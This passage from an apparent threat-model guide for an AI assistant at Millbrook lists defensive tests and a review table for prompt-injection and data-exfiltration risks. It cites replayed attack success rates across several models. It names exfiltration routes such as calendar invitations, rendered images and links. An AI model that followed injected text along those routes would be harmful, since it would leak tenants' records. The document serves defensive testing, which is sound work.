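Seven developers from the company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied said they would need templates or checklists, short training sessions and a link to their ticket system before they used such methods regularly. These are first impressions, since the developers had read a report on the methods without applying them, but their advice takes little effort to follow.

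### Tests to run

1. **Replace the model with a script that always tries to send a tenant's record outside.** Start a session that has read outside text and see whether the tool gateway refuses. This tests the control without depending on the model's behaviour.
2. **Forward an outside email from a staff account.** Check whether the index still labels it as outside text, then repeat with a copied paragraph and a saved attachment.
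3. **Ask about a restricted file from a junior account.** The answer should contain nothing from it.
4. **Put an outside image and a link into an answer.** The display should remove both before the browser requests anything.
5. **Revoke a test account in the middle of a session.** Record how long it keeps working.
6. **Submit a correctly signed model that fails its evaluation.** The registry should refuse it.
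7. **Give a red team several days and let it see the result of each attempt.** Record the number of attempts before the first success as well as the success rate.

The last test should cover the complete product, because the software around the model controls what it reads and what it can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one such test, a three-week public contest that targets production agent software and offers prizes for successful injections.

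### Changes that require revision

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, such as a calendar | The assumption that mail is the only way out, since an invitation can carry text to an outsider | Every row that ends in an action, and test 1 with the new tool |
| A new data source, such as a tenants' web portal | The list of who can write to the index, and the labels | The index rows, the retrieval measurement and test 2 |
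| A new model, or another round of fine-tuning | The obedience rate and the evaluation results | The supplier and training rows, and tests 6 and 7 |
| A new embedding model | The retrieval rate | The retrieval measurement |
| A new group of users, such as contractors | The access that each adversary starts with | The whole adversary column, and test 3 |

Changing the model can raise or lower the figures. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their set of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Changing a setting can also matter. On Kimi K2, 30% worked when the model reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't. Millbrook should therefore treat a model with a changed setting as a new model until it has rerun the tests.

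Some of these changes happen without a project or a meeting, such as when a supplier updates a hosted component or an administrator connects another mailbox to the index. The team can have the deployment system compare the current tools, data sources and model hash with those recorded in the threat model, and block a release when they differ. A scheduled review covers changes that the comparison misses.
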